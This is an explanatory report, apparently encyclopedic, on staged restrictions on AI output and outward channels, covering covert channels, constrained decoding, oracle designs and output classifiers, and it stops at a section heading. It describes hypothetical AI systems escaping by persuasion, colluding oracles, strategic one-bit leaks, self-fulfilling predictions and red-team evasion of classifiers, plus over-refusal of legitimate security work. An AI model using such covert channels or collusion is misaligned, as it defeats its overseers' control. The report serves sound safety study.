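# Staged limits on what an AI system can say and send

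## What a leash on an AI system is

A leash on an AI system is a restriction on the system's answers, connections or actions that a human supervisor can tighten or relax. Companies already place many such restrictions on chatbots and on AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task with software tools), usually under other names such as content filters, sandboxes, permissions and approval prompts. Because the restrictions are adjustable, the people who run a system can start with strict limits and change them after watching what it does, rather than decide at the outset how much trust it deserves. One part of the subject, how to stop a program from leaking the secrets it handles, comes from computer security and is more than fifty years old.

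### A hospital assistant

A hospital, for example, might run an assistant based on a large language model. Staff type in questions, such as the maximum dose of a drug for a patient with poor kidney function, and the assistant answers using the patient's record and the hospital's guidelines. It drafts discharge letters, which a doctor reads, corrects and sends. It can also message local pharmacies to ask whether they have a drug in stock or to pass on a changed prescription. A senior pharmacist and a network engineer, who together are the assistant's supervisor, watch it and set its restrictions. The nurses and doctors who ask it questions are its users.

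The replies and the draft letters are answers, meaning text that the system gives to the person using it. The pharmacy link is an outward channel, meaning any other route through which the system can send information or act outside itself. The risks differ because a wrong dose in an answer does harm only if a member of staff believes it, whereas a pharmacy may prepare a wrong dose from a message before anyone at the hospital has read it. The same text can also change category without any change in the model. If the hospital lets the assistant email its discharge letters directly, those letters now leave through an outward channel.

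Suppose the supervisor wants to stop the assistant from changing prescriptions. The engineer could close the pharmacy connection in the hospital's network so that none of the assistant's messages get through. This is a disconnect, a technical barrier that closes an outward channel whether or not the system cooperates. The supervisor could instead leave the connection open and set a permission rule, which specifies which uses of a channel are allowed, forbidden or in need of approval. The rule might let the assistant ask about stock, forbid it to include a patient's name when it asks, and require a pharmacist's approval for any change of dose. This keeps the connection useful, but how strong the rule is depends on what enforces it. If the rule exists only as an instruction to the model, it holds only as long as the model follows instructions.

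The hospital can group these restrictions into defined stages, ordered from strict to loose. At the strictest stage, staff get answers but the pharmacy link stays closed. At the next, the link is open, but a pharmacist reviews every message before it goes out. At a looser stage, stock queries go out without review, and only prescription changes wait for a pharmacist. The supervisor might loosen the restrictions after a month without problems, and tighten them again the same afternoon that a pharmacy reports a message that makes no sense.

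### The confinement problem

A disconnect closes the route the engineer had in mind. But the assistant still has to read patient records to be useful, and it could in principle pass on whatever it can read by a route nobody thought to close. Butler Lampson described this difficulty for ordinary programs in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called the service, on confidential data. If the service does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but if it leaks the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from transmitting information to anyone except the customer who called it.

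Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak a customer's data. For example, the service could save the data in a file that its owner can read later. Less obviously, it could use the bill, since the owner needs a copy to get paid and the service could choose an amount that stands for something in the data. The number of possible bills limits how much can leak this way. If the amount can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, one bill can carry 10 bits, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. If the owner may charge only one of three flat prices, the maximum is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more.

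The simplest complete solution is total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program at all. Lampson considered it quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed a set of weaker rules instead:

- A confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next.
- Any program that it calls must either have the customer's trust or be under confinement too.
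- The customer, and not the service, determines everything that goes into the remaining channels. (Lampson called this masking.)

When the last rule is applied to the bill, the customer writes the invoice. Lampson pointed out that this arrangement, though it sounds absurd, is already used in industrial purchasing, where the vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum due, and the vendor can refuse the order.

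His final category was the covert channel, which he defined as a channel "not intended for information transfer at all". His example was the load on a shared computer. A service can alternate between heavy and light work, and another program on the same machine can detect the slowdowns and read them as a code. The channel may be slow and noisy, but suitable coding makes it reliable as long as the service has some effect on the system. The operating system can mask the signal by slowing the program down or generating spurious activity, but this makes the system less efficient. If the customer can tolerate a little leakage, it's more efficient to limit the channel's capacity.

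In 1973, Lampson classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel because it exists to carry information, namely the price. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses "covert channel" more broadly, to include a secret hidden in the bill. This report uses the broader meaning, which is more convenient for AI systems because their ordinary answers have plenty of room for hidden content. A covert channel here is any route that carries information it wasn't designed to carry, including a code in the last digits of an invoice.

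Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He defined AI confinement as the challenge of restricting an artificially intelligent entity to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, by legitimate or covert channels, unless the "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange. This is stricter than Lampson's problem in one respect, because it covers incoming as well as outgoing information. It also explicitly allows a person or body to authorise more or less communication, and Yampolskiy proposed a protocol with graded levels of communication. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, he called long-term secure confinement unlikely and hoped only to give researchers more time. His example of a covert channel there is an AI that signals in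 Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

If some leakage is unavoidable, Lampson's ceiling still limits it to the channel's capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. Twelve monthly bills at 10 bits each could leak at most 120 bits a year, which is far too little for one medical record. Schroeder de Witt accepts this arithmetic but denies that it limits the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to pick out the most damaging part of the data, but an AI agent that reasons about its situation could do so. For example, it could leak whether a given patient has a particular diagnosis, which takes only one bit, so 120 bits could cover 120 patients.

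The argument only works if the sender and receiver cooperate. The sender has to be strategic, and the receiver has to know, without being told through the channel, which question the bit answers. Schroeder de Witt thinks shared background knowledge can make this possible, since two agents that know the same things about the world may settle on the same salient fact. He also grants that the old reasoning still holds where the harm is spread over many bits of the record, or where the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish that present systems behave this way, but it does mean that the hospital can't treat a few bits as harmless without considering what they could convey.

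### Who holds the leash

Several people have used the word "leash" for AI systems, and they disagree about who should be holding the other end.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested building highly capable systems so that they stop and ask for human approval before any consequential action. He conceded that "leash" was "a slight misnomer" for a limit that the model itself enforces. Such a leash is no stronger than the model's disposition to keep to it. Schulman explicitly assumed that developers had managed to make their most powerful systems do roughly what they intend. His choice is reasonable on that assumption, but a hospital that isn't sure of its assistant can't assume this.

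For Andrej Karpathy, who worked for about five years on Tesla's driver-assistance software, the person doing the work holds the leash. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he told programmers to "keep the AI on the leash" because a coding assistant can produce a 1,000-line change instantly, but a human still has to check it for bugs and security holes. He advised asking for small, concrete pieces that a person can verify quickly. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces the scheme from his slides, in which better displays speed up the checking and the leash improves the output to be checked. Karpathy also described an "autonomy slider", with which the user of a code editor lets the AI complete a line, rewrite a selected passage, change a file, or work across the whole project.

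He has loosened his practice since then. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a blog account of a later interview, after the model releases of December 2025 he couldn't remember when he had last corrected the system, and he trusted it "more and more". So his 2025 advice reflects the tools of that year. His case is also an example of one user lengthening the leash on his own, without defined stages, as his good experiences with the system accumulated.

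In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum objected to the common demand for regulatory "guardrails", by which they meant fixed rules that ban a use or prescribe a design. They argued that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for a regulator to know in advance which rules to set. A ban on racial variables, for example, won't end discrimination if a model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. They proposed that the law instead require each firm to run a management system for its own AI risks, with continuing human oversight, much as a dog owner lets the dog explore but keeps hold of the leash. They still accepted fixed performance tests for narrow products such as an AI-assisted car brake.

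One accident they recount shows how much a leash depends on the person holding it. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but it never identified her as a person or determined whether their paths would meet. The operator who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

"Leash" here has a narrower sense than it does in law, since it concerns a particular system and the people who run it rather than a firm's duties to a regulator. As in Coglianese and Crum, the limit is adjustable and somebody has to be paying attention. The model doesn't have to enforce the limit itself, unlike in Schulman's version. The leash covers how much work a system hands over at once, as Karpathy's does, and also what the system can send.

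### Supervisors and observers

"Observer" is a poor name for the person watching the assistant because it already has a technical meaning that is nearly the opposite of what a leash needs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, who is whoever issued the request, whether a human or another AI. The paper keeps the model, its tools and the request the same across all five levels to show that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from capability.

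| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent, and can take over its work |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to resolve a blocker, supply a password or sign off a consequential action |
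| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs; can press an emergency off-switch |

The observer is the least involved user on the scale and cannot give input or redirect the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the same five levels but leaves out the observer's off-switch, describing the user at the top level as someone who "only has the ability to monitor".

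"Supervisor" fits better. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight. They define control as operational measures before or during a system's use that prevent failures, and oversight as review after the event or work on policy and governance. They add that oversight can prevent a failure only if some means of control exists to act on its findings. The hospital's supervisor exercises oversight by reading last week's pharmacy messages and control by closing the link.

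The supervisor and the user can also be different people with different powers. A nurse who asks the assistant to arrange a prescription and then leaves to see a patient may be an observer in Feng's sense for the next ten minutes. During that time, the engineer can still cut the connection or change the rule so that the next message waits for approval. These interventions change what Feng and colleagues call agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it shrinks when an agent has fewer tools. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent's design lets it run without user involvement. An agent with only a calculator can have high autonomy and low agency if it works unattended all day. The hospital can lower the assistant's agency by removing its pharmacy link, or separately lower its autonomy by making it ask before each message.

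## Limiting the form and length of answers

A supervisor can restrict an answer in advance by fixing its form. The simplest restriction is a maximum length. A template goes further by fixing most of the wording and leaving only blanks to fill in, as in "Maximum dose: __ mg every __ hours". With a fixed list, the system can only choose from set answers, such as "yes", "no" and "ask a pharmacist". The hospital could put any of these restrictions in its instructions to the assistant, but instructions only make other answers less likely. Software outside the model has to enforce the form to rule other answers out.

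### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the draw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure roughly like this:

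1. Someone writes down the permitted form as a list, a pattern or a schema (a description of the fields that a structured answer must contain).
2. Software converts the form into a table. For each point that an answer can have reached, the table gives the tokens that would keep it within the form.
3. At each step the software looks up the current point and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
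4. The probabilities of the remaining tokens scale up to total one, and the software draws from those.

The mask is the set of tokens permitted at a given step. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines it exactly, using *L* for the set of permitted answers and *x* for the text so far. A token is permitted if adding it to *x* produces a member of *L* or the beginning of one. The end-of-answer token is permitted only if *x* is already a member of *L*. With the pharmacist list, the opening mask contains "yes", "no" and "ask", along with fragments such as "y". After "ask", the answer can't stop, because "ask" alone isn't on the list, and the mask contains only tokens that lead towards "ask a pharmacist".

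Prompting and further training can make a bad answer unlikely but not impossible. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model write database queries under a mask that accepted any well-formed name where a column name belonged. All 90 queries in one test set named a column that didn't exist. When they instead built the list of permitted names from the database while the model was writing, the model could no longer output invented names. The hospital could do the same with its templates, so that the blank for a drug accepts only drugs on the pharmacy's current list.

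The mask guarantees the form of an answer but not its truth. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a grammatical database query can still retrieve the wrong data, and an answer that fits its schema can still be false.

Fixed formats can lower the quality of answers, and a mask can even produce an answer to which the model gave a very low probability. Suppose the list of permitted answers contains only "stop" and "continue at half dose". Without a mask, the model would begin with "stop" 40% of the time and "continue at" 60% of the time, but 95% of the time it would follow "continue at" with "full dose", which the list excludes. The mask allows "continue at" because a permitted answer starts with it, then forces "half dose", so "continue at half dose" comes out 60% of the time. If the software instead let the model write complete answers and discarded the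 forbidden ones, that answer would make up only 7% of the rest (3% against 40% for "stop"). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general result that sampling under a mask always produces a permitted answer but doesn't in general preserve the model's relative probabilities for the permitted answers. An entry such as "none of these" gives the model an option when no other answer fits, but it doesn't remove the distortion.

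A strict answer format can also prevent a model from using tools. Many agents call a tool by writing a specially marked passage in their output, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a model can't write these markers while a schema that doesn't include them is in force. If the hospital's assistant uses the pharmacy link this way, a strict format would block its access to the link, even if the supervisor didn't intend that.

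### How many bits an answer can carry

An answer chosen from a list *L* carries at most log₂|*L*| bits, where |*L*| is the number of entries. That gives 1 bit for yes or no and 5 bits for a list of 32. Silence counts as an entry, so if the assistant can decline to answer a yes/no question, there are three possible outcomes and its response carries up to 1.6 bits. The time it takes to reply can be a covert channel that carries additional information, unless the software releases every answer after the same delay.

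Only the blanks in a template can carry information. If the dose template accepts 100 doses and 4 intervals, it has 400 possible answers, or 8.6 bits. Zhang and colleagues use a similar measure for any masked text, adding up log₂ of the number of tokens the mask allows at each step. Fixed wording adds zero. In one of their examples, a blank that accepted any name allowed 32,451 tokens at its first step alone, which is about 15 bits, so a single loosely restricted blank can add more than the entire dose template.

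Free text can carry far more information. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses a set of 93 common characters. A message of 100 such characters can take 93¹⁰⁰ forms, so it can carry up to 654 bits. One of the models in the study has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens that average 4.79 characters each, so a 3,000-character page is about 626 tokens long. At up to 16.6 bits per token, the page can carry up to about 10,400 bits.

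Nearly all of those pages would be gibberish, which a reader would notice. If the page has to pass for ordinary English, the amount it can hide is limited by its entropy, which is how unpredictable the text is, on average, to someone who has read everything before it. Claude Shannon's classic estimate for English was about 1 bit per character. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token from a language model, which is consistent with Shannon's estimate. At that rate, a page can hide about 3,000 bits. This may be somewhat high, since Scheibner and colleagues found that English keeps getting more predictable as the preceding text grows to around 10,000 characters.

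| Form of the answer | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One entry from a list of 32 | 32 | 5 bits |
| Dose template with two blanks | 400 | 8.6 bits |
| 100 characters of free text | 93¹⁰⁰ | 654 bits |
| A page that reads as ordinary English | | about 3,000 bits |
| A page of any tokens at all | 100,278⁶²⁶ | about 10,400 bits |

These limits apply to each answer, so the total amount a system can send grows with the number of questions. A hospital that asks 200 yes/no questions a day lets its assistant send a page's worth of bits in 15 days. (Bandwidth caps on networks use the same arithmetic, in bits per second.) *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares a system that may say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" with one that may give a probability to three significant figures. The longer answer, at roughly 10 bits, leaves more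 room for a secret message, but people may need fewer follow-up questions.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, asked how to get useful answers from an oracle that is motivated to escape. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escape earns it the highest possible reward, and at least one output, *e*, would trick or persuade people into releasing it. Under these assumptions, an oracle with no limits on its output will give *e*.

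Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from an allowed list *L* that doesn't contain *e*. People could vet each entry by hand, or they could estimate the length *K* of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no method for estimating *K*.

The oracle still needs a reason to pick a good answer. In their example, *L* is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. The people running the oracle wait a week, find the rank *r* of the company it chose, and pay it

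R = (|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1).

With 32 companies, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for picking the best performer, 30/31 (about 0.97) for the second best and 0 for the worst. The reward can also come from a subjective judgement. For example, a funder deciding which research project deserves money could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

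The reward must cover only a single episode: one question, one answer and the wait for the result. An oracle that also cared about later episodes could give a series of answers that are each harmless but lead to its release when someone combines them.

Using two oracles can also defeat a limit on message length. Suppose the supervisor is confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If the supervisor asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, the combined answer will be one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, but the supervisor has vetted only the 32 individual messages. If neither oracle gets its reward until both halves are in, each can do better by supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

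Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the split if someone can check the first half, give the reward and shut down that oracle before starting the next. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries spread evenly over 32 pages, and one entry is wrong. The first oracle names a page, an accountant adds it up and confirms that it doesn't balance, and a second oracle then names one of the 32 entries on it. The share question can't be split this way because nobody can tell whether the first half of the answer is right until the week is over, and by then the second half is useless.

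If a mask enforces the list, the system can't output *e*, whatever it is trying to do. The single-episode reward protects only if the system is trying to do well in the current episode alone, and a developer can't confirm that just by pointing to the reward formula from training. Anyone who doubts it has to treat a month of short answers as one long message.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't stop its answer from changing the outcome it predicts. If investors trust the oracle, they may buy shares in whichever company it names, raising the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where the best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle then chooses the outcome instead of predicting it.

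### The counterfactual oracle

Their other design puts no limit on the length of answers. Instead, it removes the reward for influencing whoever reads them. For each question, chance decides whether anybody will see the answer:

- Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read its answer afterwards.
- Occasionally, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true outcome and pays the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.

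The reward is

R = I_E × S(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a formula whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². If *F* is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 always scores −25, whereas an answer of 10 scores 0 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −50.

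The oracle earns reward only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it chooses *o* for that case. Since nobody reads *o* then, it can't influence anyone, and the oracle does best by giving the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees its prediction. Persuading a reader to release it would earn nothing, because by then the oracle has already shut down with zero reward. The answers people do read are still useful, because the oracle has to answer before it can know whether its answer will be erased.

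The erasures have to be genuine, which can be expensive. If the question is whether a treatment works, in an erasure somebody must test the treatment without having seen the oracle's answer. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 neurons) as a counterfactual oracle for 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the prediction became public, it affected investors and customers, so the company instead made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the oracle publicly predicted 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

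The network learned only from erasures, so it learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw a prediction. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not on the public predictions that its users see. By the formula, even if the network were perfectly trained, every profit would be 30% above its public prediction, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies.

The design avoids rewarding an oracle for public predictions that make themselves true. Under the same formula, a public prediction of 10.5 for the company that would have made 6 comes true exactly, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in public could get a perfect score by announcing 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75%. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the general concern that oracles rewarded for accuracy have an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable,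 which can be dangerous even when no prediction exactly fulfils itself.

The counterfactual answer is useful only for some questions. If the hospital asks how many patients will arrive next week so that it can postpone operations, it wants to know what would happen without the warning. But the counterfactual answer is the wrong number for an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit.

The guarantee also depends on the automatic scorer, which still reads the answer in an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke make it a condition that the scorer must not be open to manipulation. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* asked how anyone would build a scorer and a container secure against a superintelligence, and the reply was that this was part of what still needed working out. The idea is easier to apply to less capable systems. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online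 supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equates the design with an ordinary kind of machine learning in which the training episodes are chosen at random. In practice, this means nobody should act on a prediction that will become training data until the outcome is known.

### Safe questions

Yampolskiy restricted the questions put to the AI. He called a question safe if a person could find the answer without the AI's help. His example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks they are equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. If the wrong one goes first, the world still gets a cure, but three years later.

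He considered this safe because the two answers are equally likely in advance, people could settle the matter without the AI, and the answer fits in a single bit, which leaves little room to hide anything else. He also suggested that a group of experts review each question before anyone asks it.

A hostile AI choosing between the scientist's two answers can at most double the chance of any bad outcome compared with a coin toss. Here, the chance of a three-year delay rises from 50% to 100%. For a list *L* of possible answers, the risk can rise by a factor of at most |*L*|, because a random draw gives the average risk over all the entries, and the worst entry's risk can't be more than |*L*| times that average. The maximum factor is therefore 32 for a 5-bit answer and 1,024 for two of them together. This limit is only reassuring if people would have been willing to draw an answer from the list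 at random, as the scientist was.

Few useful questions are like that. Somebody has to reduce the problem to a short list before asking. In the cancer example, the scientist must already have found two plausible cures, which is most of the work. A nurse's question about a maximum dose fails for a different reason: nobody would toss a coin between two doses, even though the staff could look up the answer themselves. The hospital could safely ask which of two equally good suppliers to call first, but it has little need for a language model to decide that. People may also start to allow slightly less safe questions if a system keeps giving excellent answers to safe ones.

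Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. He required every entry to include an automatic way of checking the answer, and remarked that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the designs worked. *Contest*, the announcement, shows how much setup a question can need. To learn which team to fund, the organisers first commit to funding two random teams for a year and comparing the results if they don't see the oracle's answer. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle were to have it predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves. This is a much broader use than choosing between two cures, but it gives up the limit on length.

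### When one bit is enough

The slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* describe a small number of multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy, since with a few bits "there's no room to hide messages or tricks". Schroeder de Witt disputes this inference from few bits to little harm, because a strategic system can use a single bit to convey the most damaging fact it has.

Rare facts are even harder to contain, because sending them takes less than one bit per patient. A diagnosis that applies to half of all patients has an entropy of 1 bit, but one that applies to 1 in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always no and a good code uses very few bits for the expected case. A list of which patients out of 120 have the rarer diagnosis therefore takes about 10 bits on average, which a single invoice could carry if its amount had 1,024 possible values.

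Schroeder de Witt accepts that limits on capacity can still support a conclusion about harm, provided that at least one of three further facts holds:

- **The sender isn't strategic.** Ordinary programs meet this condition.
- **The sender and receiver can't coordinate.** Without enough shared knowledge, the receiver can't tell which fact the bit refers to.
- **The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.** A 5-bit answer meets this condition if the harm requires a whole medical record, but for the 1-in-100 diagnosis the limit would have to be under 0.08 bits per patient, which in practice means closing the channel.

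The hospital would struggle to show that either of the first two conditions holds. Its assistant learned its behaviour from data, so there is no complete specification to check it against, and any other language model is likely to have learned from much of the same public text. The capacity condition is more promising, because the hospital can meet it by withholding the fact from the assistant. For example, if the assistant never sees diagnoses while it writes stock queries, it has none to leak in those queries.

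Schroeder de Witt agrees that shared knowledge works like a codebook that both sides already own, as in data compression, which engineers have always allowed for when they measure channels. But he argues that the agents decide what to compress, and can base that decision on the damage it would do. His evidence that present systems could do this is suggestive but incomplete. He cites studies in which language models settle on the same obvious choice without communicating, and others that find preliminary signs of simple hidden messages between models. These studies test the abilities separately, and some of the further support comes from work that isn't yet public. He presents the argument as a limit on what a security proof can establish, which requires only that nobody can rule the behaviour out.

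The argument also depends on the receiver gaining something from the bit. A nurse who can already open the patient's record learns no secret from the assistant's reply, so answers that stay on the ward carry little risk of a leak. The risk is greater if the same reply goes to the patient's employer.

On the ward, a wrong answer is the greater danger, and none of the three conditions helps with that. If a nurse asks whether penicillin is safe for a patient who is allergic to it, a false "yes" is only one bit long but could kill the patient. It requires no code or accomplice, and a system with no strategy could give it by mistake.

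## Checking messages before they are released

A "yes" in a fixed form can still be wrong, even fatally, so the supervisor may also want to check the content of each message before it reaches anyone. The first check is usually a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Most messages are then released based on the score alone, and a person reads only the doubtful ones.

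### From the model to the recipient

Suppose the hospital's assistant writes to a pharmacy: "Please change this patient's methotrexate to 10 mg once a day." Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. On its way out, the message goes through four steps:

1. The model generates the text, and software outside the model puts it in a queue.
2. A classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1.
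3. The software compares the score with thresholds that the supervisor has chosen. It might release anything below 0.2 and block anything above 0.9.
4. If the score falls in between, the software either rewrites the message or holds it for a reviewer, a person who decides whether it goes out.

Rewriting works for faults that software can remove without changing the point of the message, such as a patient's name in a stock query. It's a bad way to handle the methotrexate order, because the software would have to determine the right dose. A rewritten message also needs a new score.

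The score depends on what the classifier is given. The methotrexate order looks like any other prescription change, so a classifier that sees only the message may well give it a low score. A classifier that also sees the patient's record is more likely to catch the error.

### Streaming or holding

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing each word as the model produces it. Software can check a streamed answer and cut it off partway, but by then the user has read everything before the cut. If the software holds the answer until it is complete, the classifier can check the whole text, but the user has to wait. At 50 tokens a second, a page of 626 tokens takes more than 12 seconds, which a busy nurse would notice. Nobody at the pharmacy is watching the words appear, so the hospital can hold its outgoing messages with almost no downside.

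Streaming also makes the classifier's task harder, because it has to judge unfinished text. "Change the methotrexate to 10 mg once a" could end with "week", which would be a correct order, or "day", which could be fatal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to predict after every token whether the finished answer would be harmful. In training, each partial answer got the same label as the complete answer it came from.

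Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that if the same harmless opening leads to one harmful answer and one harmless answer, this kind of training pushes the opening's score towards 50%. They gave more weight to the positions that looked most harmful, and averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer. This suits their purpose of catching long, detailed instructions for making weapons. It would suit the methotrexate order less well, because a single word can make that order dangerous.

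The software around the classifier also has to act on the score immediately. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, a bug allowed this software to send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had beaten the classifier completely.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a compromise between streaming an answer and holding it until it has been checked. The answer streams normally while classifiers monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the classifiers' results suggest that harmful text is coming, the stream pauses while a separate check runs, so only users whose answers trigger a pause have to wait.

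### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its classifiers mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used language models to generate example questions and answers for each kind, then trained one classifier on these to check users' questions and another to check the model's answers. To cover a new danger, the team can add a category to the list and generate more examples.

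Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden test questions, but this version also refused many more ordinary questions than later ones did. In automated tests, an improved version refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused 38 more of every 10,000 ordinary queries and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

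Cunningham and colleagues found that the answer classifier missed some harmful answers because it read them without the question. They replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together but needs 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they put a less demanding check in front of it.

In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes. For one pair of openly available models, a probe needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, and a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the full classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and the classifier's scores.

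| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The reduction in compute is large and fairly clear. The gain in security over the two middle designs is less certain, because the last row is based on only one weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier's figure is based on two in 226,000.

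The refusal figures count every refusal, including justified ones, so they give only an upper limit on wrongful refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate, from a month of real traffic, with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But they measured the older design's rate at 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

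### How Astra refuses cyber requests

To prevent cyberattacks, OpenAI uses similar checks in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will review code for security flaws and write patches, but it refuses more advanced work such as proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used.

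OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some requests, runs classifiers while people use it, and looks for misuse afterwards. In tests with requests designed to get around the training, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies a stricter standard to accounts that it considers higher-risk, so the same request can get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

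The public version of Astra refuses because of these restrictions, not a lack of skill. In OpenAI's tests of defensive security work, Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-writing tasks under the default restrictions and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for approved security teams. Defenders use such exploits to decide which flaws to fix first, so the default restrictions also block legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that its checks may also interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

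A separate monitor looks for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions while Astra works. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI accepts that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. For an outward channel, this is weaker protection than a queue that holds each message until it has been checked.

### Why most held messages are harmless

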